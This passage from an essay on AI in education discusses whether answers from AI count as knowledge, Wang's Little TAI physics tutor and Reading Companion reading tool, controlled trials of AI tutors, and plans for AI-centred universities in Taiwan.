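The term is easier to defend if it refers to the user's reasons. Weinberger, in *Knowledge in the Age of AI*, uses Socrates to explain that a lucky guess is not knowledge even when it is correct, because the guesser lacks a justification. Dalton (2025), in *Can We Still Know?*, argues that generative AI undermines the role of justification in knowledge. On this reading, 40 metres is knowledge for the student who worked out the average speed and virtual knowledge for the one who copied the number. This fits Wang's definition well, because the definition includes the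 user's question and assumptions. Kvarkadabra objects that calling a model a mere predictor of the next word is like saying the brain merely transmits electrical signals, but this does not affect the reading, because how the model produced the answer matters less than what the user can say in support of it.

A serious reply to this draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People learn the temperature from a thermometer without being able to explain how it works. A model's long record of right answers would provide the same kind of support, at least for well-defined calculations. A physicist has good reason to accept such a model's answer without following every step, provided her problem resembles the ones it has got right before.

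The reply doesn't apply to the question about the war. An examiner can count a model's right answers in physics because well-defined problems have right answers. There is no answer key for how much of the war was Germany's fault, so nobody can calculate how often a model gets it right, and a good record in physics is weak evidence about its historical judgment. The user needs reasons she can follow herself, or a historian she has grounds to trust.

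She can ask the model for its reasons, but they will be virtual knowledge too. Chen recommends that teachers question students face to face about their work, because this will soon expose those who let AI do it. Questioning exposes bluffing only if the questioner understands the replies, and it is less reliable with a chatbot. Little TAI apologised under questioning for an answer that was right, and a model can also defend a wrong answer fluently.

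This is presumably why the Fudan University philosopher Wang Jinlin (王金林, 2025) writes in *生成式理性* that human experts are irreplaceable in assessing what AI produces, though he also describes knowledge as increasingly made by people and machines together. "Irreplaceable" is too strong for mathematics, where software can check a formal proof line by line. It may also become too strong for history, if models come to weigh evidence better than most historians.

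Even then, a person who acts on an answer remains responsible for having accepted it. This hardly matters in a pub quiz, but a voter who blames one country for a war, or a mediator who tells two parents what a court would decide, owes other people an explanation. Saying that the model is usually right will not satisfy someone who wants to know why it is right in their case.

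## Can AI help to teach humanistic literacy?

Students mostly use AI to finish assignments, but they develop humanistic literacy by doing the work those assignments were meant to require. This problem illustrates Wang's remark that AI optimises a task while education is about a person. In his 2023 slides, Wang responded that teachers should broaden their approach so that students direct and pace their own learning and use AI to reach their own goals.

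By October 2024, Wang was criticizing his fellow educators for being too attached to fitting AI into some theory of teaching. He wrote that this only produces another robot teacher and lets the AI's mistakes into the classroom. He would rather build a good environment, let students explore a subject with AI in many directions, and leave each of them to find a point worth pursuing. He believes this would work better than deliberate guidance and have a longer-lasting effect.

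Wang explains the idea by comparing two ways of making an AI. In the older, rule-based approach, programmers write the rules, such as one that marks any email containing a certain phrase as junk. In the data-driven approach, they give a neural network thousands of emails, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it sorts them well. The programmers still choose settings, called hyperparameters, such as the network's size. Wang compares the student to the network. In conventional teaching, the teacher writes rules into the student. In the alternative, AI's virtual knowledge supplies the data, the teacher sets the environment and the range of material, and the student's own parameters change in response to the results.

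Wang doubted whether this would suit students who dislike learning on their own, and there are other reasons for caution. A network trains on far more examples than a student could read in a lifetime. Its output also doesn't have to come with an explanation, whereas a student who senses that a source is biased still needs to learn to say why. Good history teachers do teach rules, such as asking who wrote a document and who is missing from it.

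Wang is less radical in practice than the comparison suggests. He says his group designed Little TAI's instructions according to the theory of interactive learning, which is more or less what he had criticised others for. Somebody has to design the environment, and they need some idea of how people learn, so this isn't a serious inconsistency. But it means that students explore within rules that Wang's group has chosen.

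### Three circles and nine areas

In his July 2026 lecture, Wang also presented a plan for an environment that a whole university could provide. National Taiwan Normal University describes it as three circles with three areas in each. The inner circle is for students, who need courses in AI literacy, help with studying basic subjects on their own, and what Wang calls 體感人際與情意深化, roughly "embodied contact with other people and a deepening of feeling", so that they develop a sound character. The middle circle is for teachers and researchers, and covers new ways of teaching with AI, using AI to deepen research, and teamwork across disciplines. The outer circle connects the university to society through computing power, staff and money, through cooperation with industry, and through data governance and better administration. Wang expects the circles to support one another.

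Human relationships therefore get only one area out of nine, but it is in the inner circle, on the same level as AI courses, which gives them a stronger position than a closing paragraph on human values would. This area is also the hardest to turn into a project. The published account of the lecture describes Little TAI for self-study and AI coding tools that help teachers mark essay questions much faster, but it gives no comparable example for feeling and human contact. One may not be needed, since students have long made friends at university without a programme. Still, administrators tend to fund what they can measure, and a university could complete most of the plan without doing anything deliberate about this area.

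The marking tools show how the areas can conflict. An essay question is one of the few ways a teacher can see how a student reasons. If software reads the answers, the teacher may have more time to talk to students but will know less about what they think. Whether this is a gain depends on how the teacher uses the time saved.

Wang ended the lecture by comparing education to growing trees. He said a teacher can't decide the final shape of a tree but can loosen the soil and let the roots go deep.

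### Little TAI

Little TAI has the longest record of any part of this environment. Yu-en Ou (歐予恩), then a master's student in physics, gave it the character of a lively, funny third-year student who is very good at physics. The character has short hair and wears tetrahedral earrings. Wang explains in his slides that a female character was meant to counter stereotypes about who does well in science and to make both men and women comfortable asking questions.

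The program appears in a box beside the course notes. According to National Tsing Hua University's launch announcement, it offers ready-made openings such as "I don't understand the textbook" and "I want someone to discuss this with", so students don't have to learn to write prompts. It can also set practice questions, derive formulas, and write code for calculations and graphs. Ou hoped it would make up for the shortage of human assistants in physics classes of more than a hundred students. In a chapter on such programs, OECD (2026) likewise recommends using them to supplement human assistants, for example with detailed feedback at any hour, rather than replace them.

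Wang's group also built Little TAI into the course. New students could use it to study calculus that they needed but had not learned in their last year of school. Some homework questions required it, human assistants demonstrated it in problem classes, and students who needed to make up for an exam could write a project report with its help.

By 2025 the AI teaching assistant 小TAI had spread from Wang's own course to about 1,600 new science and engineering students, according to the abstract of a talk he gave at National Tsing Hua University. The third version breaks problems into stages and marks handwritten homework. In July 2026 Wang offered a free trial to about 50 teachers at other universities and high schools (Wang, 2026, *清華大學AI助教「小TAI」對外開放大學及高中教師試用申請（8/1–8/15）*). Those who continue pay only for maintenance and the use of the commercial model. They can also read their students' conversations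 with the program, which should help them notice who is only collecting answers. But students who know a teacher is reading may stop asking embarrassing questions.

In the same post, Wang reports that students who discussed problems with Little TAI in depth improved markedly, while those who only asked it for answers fell behind. He calls the analysis preliminary and gives no figures. The pattern is plausible, but it would also appear if the program had no effect.

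Suppose 50 students in a class become keener on physics during the term and 50 lose interest. The keen students gain 5 marks and the others lose 5, whatever software they use. If 40 of the keen students and 10 of the others like to discuss problems with the program, those 50 gain 3 marks on average, because (40 × 5 − 10 × 5) ÷ 50 = 3. The other 50, who just take answers from it, lose 3 on average. Interest in physics explains the whole difference, because the students chose for themselves how to use the program. Wang's word "relative" is also a problem if it means standing in the class, because one group's rise then forces another down even if everybody learned more than before.

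The lecture also included the more hopeful claim that Little TAI particularly helps students in the middle and lower part of the class and so narrows the gap. Both this and the other finding could be true, but only if enough of the weaker students discuss problems instead of asking for answers. Wang could test both claims fairly easily as the program spreads. If the new teachers drew lots to decide which classes started this term and which next term, who used it would no longer depend on how keen the students were.

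### What controlled trials found

Two experiments with other AI tutors avoided self-selection. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutor version of that chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutor version with solutions, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

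During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. So the restrictions removed most of the harm, but the tutor group's advantage in practice disappeared once students had to work alone.

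Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, got a much better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home from an AI tutor and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving, with the two methods swapped for half of them. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Because every student tried both methods, differences in keenness between groups can't explain the result. But the researchers tested students soon after each lesson, so it's less clear how much they would have remembered a year later.

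The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Harvard students used the tutor to learn new material through a carefully planned sequence of steps, while the Turkish students used theirs for extra practice after a teacher's lesson. Both experiments support Wang's view that a university should build its own tool instead of just giving students a commercial chatbot. They give less support to his idea that free exploration works better than deliberate guidance, because the tools that did well guided students quite firmly.

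Bastani's team also found that students with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less. This is a problem for Wang's claim that students can experience for themselves the difference between discussing and taking answers, and that this teaches AI literacy better than abstract warnings. A student who feels that practice went well has little reason to suspect a problem, and would probably need a teacher to show her the results.

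In both experiments, students worked on problems with right answers, which the designers gave to the tutor in advance. Neither experiment tested interpretation. A tutor for history or literature needs a different kind of guidance.

### Reading Companion

An early trial in the humanities took place in Lin's course on technology and society. In 2023, groups of students read the part of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They asked ChatGPT who had supported the theory, what evidence those people offered and which instruments had produced it, then checked the answers against the text and Google. According to Wang, groups had seldom produced such rich results before, and the discussion became broader and deeper. But these results measure how well the groups did the task, which by Wang's own distinction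 doesn't establish what each student learned.

Reading Companion, which Wang's group released for testing in July 2026, is meant for one person reading a difficult text. The student or a teacher uploads the text, and the program first analyses it out of the student's sight. Wang explains that the analysis follows Hayden White, an American theorist who argued that historians turn events into a story through choices that the facts do not dictate. The program looks for these choices in four layers, then goes through the text again from the perspectives of literature, history, philosophy and sociology.

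Wang's example is the chapter on Bo Yi by the early Chinese historian Sima Qian. Bo Yi and his brother Shu Qi refused on principle to eat the grain of the new Zhou dynasty, and starved. Confucius thought they had sought goodness and found it, so they had nothing to resent. Sima Qian quotes a bitter song said to be theirs and wonders whether they were really free of resentment. He then asks whether Heaven rewards the good at all, since Confucius's best student died young while a notorious robber lived to old age.

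| Layer | White's question | The program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of speech | How does the writer picture events? | Mostly with irony, at a distance from the doctrine that Heaven favours the good |
| Plot | What kind of story do the events become? | A tragedy, with some satire because chance decides who prospers |
| Argument | How does the writer explain events? | Through particular cases in their settings, not a general law |
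| Ideology | What attitude to the existing order does the story support? | Conservative on the surface, with radical doubt underneath |

According to the analysis, Sima Qian deliberately put the praise of loyalty and the doubt about Heaven side by side. The proposed test is whether his comments in other biographies are just as sceptical. If they are, the doubt may be a convention of the form. The analysis also separates what is stated in the text from what an interpreter infers, and includes a warning that White's Western categories may not fit Chinese history writing. Many students would learn a lot from an essay like this.

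They don't get to see it. In the next stage, the student chooses whether the program should act as a guide who asks questions, a critic who challenges her views, or an explorer who looks for new possibilities with her. She can start a side discussion from any sentence and return to the main one later, so the conversation forms a tree that records how her thinking developed. At the end, the program turns her questions, ideas and unsolved problems into reading notes.

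The hidden analysis serves the same purpose as the mathematics tutor's solutions, but it is only one reading of the chapter. Its last part, headed "my original ideas", presents doubt itself as the chapter's real protagonist, and Sima Qian's writing about Bo Yi as the reward that Heaven had withheld from him. The reading is attractive, but a student who agrees with Confucius that Bo Yi got what he wanted may face one question after another that assumes an injustice, without knowing where the questions come from. Because she never sees the analysis, she can't dispute it as she could an introduction printed in a book.

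Wang replies that seeing ready-made ideas first would get in the way of the student's own judgment. He has a point, because a beginner who reads a polished interpretation before the text will often find that same interpretation in the text. Human teachers also ask questions with an interpretation in mind, but their students can get to know a teacher's habits over a term and ask what she really thinks.

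He also replies that teachers can check and change the analysis. This is a real safeguard in a course, especially if the teacher knows the text well. It doesn't help someone who uploads a text on her own, and the version released in July was only for students. Wang adds that the analysis keeps the discussion from straying too far from the structure of the text. But the program's account of that structure is open to dispute, so the analysis can also limit the discussion to one interpretation.

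The program would meet much of the objection if it simply showed students the analysis after they finished and invited them to criticize it. Wang's group could also measure how much the analysis steers students by giving the program two opposed analyses of the same chapter and comparing the notes of students who used each version. If the notes lean toward the analysis the program was given, hiding it has not protected the students' judgment.

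The notes are a weaker part of the design because the program decides which of the student's ideas are worth keeping, and that decision is a large part of interpretation. Also, none of the steps Wang describes requires the student to read the text before discussing it, although he built Reading Companion because he objected to tools that read for students. Asking the student to write a page by hand first might help her more than adding another branch to the tree.

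### Less AI, or a university built around it

The case for restricting AI starts from this kind of exercise. Reading a hard text alone is slow and often unpleasant, and students will rarely choose to do it without help if help is available. If they learn to interpret through that struggle, better software may make matters worse because it is more tempting. National Taiwan University's *Teaching and Learning in the Age of AI* cites research that unguided or excessive use may harm memory and critical thinking, though it adds that well-designed tasks can make AI deepen learning. Taiwan's education minister, Cheng Ying-yao, calls the danger "outsourcing the brain". He still wants students to use AI, and to avoid the danger by learning to ask questions instead of just getting answers, according to 中央社's *臺師大與中研院合辦AI教育研討會 40位專家共著新書探索未來* (2026).

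Restrictions on AI are hard to enforce outside a classroom. National Taiwan Normal University has ruled that AI detection software may not be the only basis for finding a student guilty of cheating, according to 三立新聞網's *「這大學」AI治校明年6月上線！祭10條紅線* (2026). That is fair to students, but it leaves teachers who suspect that a student used AI with little evidence they can use. A ban therefore works best where teachers can watch students work, as in Wang's own written exams. For the humanities, this suggests that students should read and write without AI in class, at least at first, and use something like Reading Companion afterwards. Wang could accept that arrangement without changing position much.

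Chang Kuo-en, the president of Tunghai University in Taichung, would go in the other direction. In August 2026 he announced that Tunghai would become an "AI-native university". *東海大學張國恩打造「AI原生大學」 ViewSonic力挺 重塑智慧教學新場域* (廖, 2026) reports that by this he means a university that treats AI as a basic ability of everyone in it from the start, and redesigns education, research, governance, the campus and the training of talent accordingly, rather than one that uses a lot of AI. In his view, universities should stop adding AI to existing courses and ask again how teachers teach, how students learn and why a university exists.

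Chang's aims are closer to Wang's than the name suggests. He thinks that because AI can now generate knowledge on demand, the scarce abilities are asking important questions, judging what is true, connecting fields, creating new knowledge and protecting human values. Two months earlier, at a forum in Bangkok, he had said that teachers would shift to designing situations and projects in which students use AI to explore real problems. 徐 (2026), in *產學巨擘許勝雄、張國恩、宋曜廷曼谷發聲AI轉型又急又快以參與式學習打造AI原生代大學*, quotes him alongside Sung Yao-ting, the president of National Taiwan Normal University, who put more weight on participation and holds that AI cannot replace the abilities people gain through it.

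The best argument for Chang's plan is that when a chatbot is added to an otherwise unchanged course, students often hand in the same essays as before, but written by AI. If AI can do an assignment, the teacher needs a different one, and changing thousands of assignments one by one may be slower than rethinking the degree. Graduates will also work with AI almost everywhere, so practice with it is useful.

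So far, the visible results at Tunghai are mostly equipment, including seven computer rooms for AI, a computing centre, and a hall with a 294-inch screen and live AI interpreting. That is partly because Chang was speaking at a ceremony for donated equipment. A more lasting problem is that if a student uses AI in every part of her degree, she and her teachers may never find out what she can do without it. Chang says he wants graduates who think independently and care about others, but none of his five areas is specifically about relationships between people, which Wang does treat separately.
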